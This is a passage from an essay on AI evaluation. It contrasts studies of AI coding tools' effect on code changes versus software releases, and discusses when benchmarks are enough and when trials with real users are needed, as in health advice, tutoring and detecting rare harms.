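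Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined later stages of software development, including releases. They used records of more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, and matched each new AI user with a similarly active programmer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users now use AI privately. With all three generations of tools, programmers recorded 180 per cent more changes to code, but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases.

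These figures slightly overstate the gap. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* explains that the researchers did not estimate how the newest tools, which work unattended and cannot publish software themselves, affected releases. Without those tools, code changes increased by 140 per cent, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 30 per cent.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to steps that still depend on people, such as review and testing. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, which means more of one is a poor replacement for the other. At that elasticity, if the two count equally in a single step of production, doubling the code while human effort stays the same would raise the step's output by about 21 per cent, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent.

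They also checked four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

The two studies agree more than their headlines suggest. Pull requests come about halfway between writing code and publishing software, and on GitHub they increased to about 2.5 times their earlier level. In both cases, a manager would report a great success by counting pull requests but much less by counting releases or customers. Choosing which outcome to measure is therefore a matter of construct validity, as it is for a benchmark. Neither study establishes how valuable AI is to the software industry, because releases vary in size and GitHub's public records miss most of the software that companies write for themselves.

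### When a benchmark is enough

There are good reasons not to rely on such studies. STOP's trial took 20 months and cost about £75,000, while models saturated ARC-AGI-3 in less than half that time, at least with an adapted setup. METR's figure of 19 per cent applies to the tools of early 2025, so it is a mistake to quote it as the effect of AI on programmers today. He et al. studied one company with unlimited AI budgets, and they warn that its gains are probably close to the upper limit of what others can expect. Trials also seldom show what to fix in a system.

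For many decisions, a benchmark is a better tool than a study with users. A developer checking whether a change made a translation program worse needs an answer within the hour. A company choosing among twenty models can use test scores to discard most of them. In both cases, the systems being compared are similar and people would use them in much the same way, so the one with better output will probably also be more useful.

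That reasoning fails when the main uncertainty is what people will do with the system. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, describes a study by Andrew Bean and colleagues of health advice from language models. The models did well when given a description of a medical case, and when another model played the patient. The results were much worse when real people described the same kind of case, often in a confused way. No improvement to the written cases would have exposed this problem. A health service that wants to offer such a system to the public needs to run a trial with the public first. A government likewise needs a trial with children to find out whether AI tutors teach them more than the lessons they replace.

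A useful trial can be smaller than STOP's. In a study that Reiter describes, 20 clinicians used a program that drafted summaries of their consultations, and over seven months the evaluators timed how long they took to correct the drafts. Correcting a draft was 9 per cent faster than writing a summary from scratch. The study had no randomised comparison group, so some other change during that time may explain the difference. Even so, a clinic could see that the saving might not cover the cost of the program.

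Findings about people may also last longer than findings about models. A new model will make the 1.5-fold gain at He's company obsolete, but managers elsewhere can still expect that if programmers write twice as much code, a person or a program will have to review it.

Even a large trial can miss rare harms. Suppose a medical system gave dangerous advice to one patient in 1,000. If 857 patients used it in a trial, the same number as in STOP's tailored group, there would be a 42 per cent chance that none of them received dangerous advice. A hospital that adopted the system after a successful trial would still have to watch for such cases.
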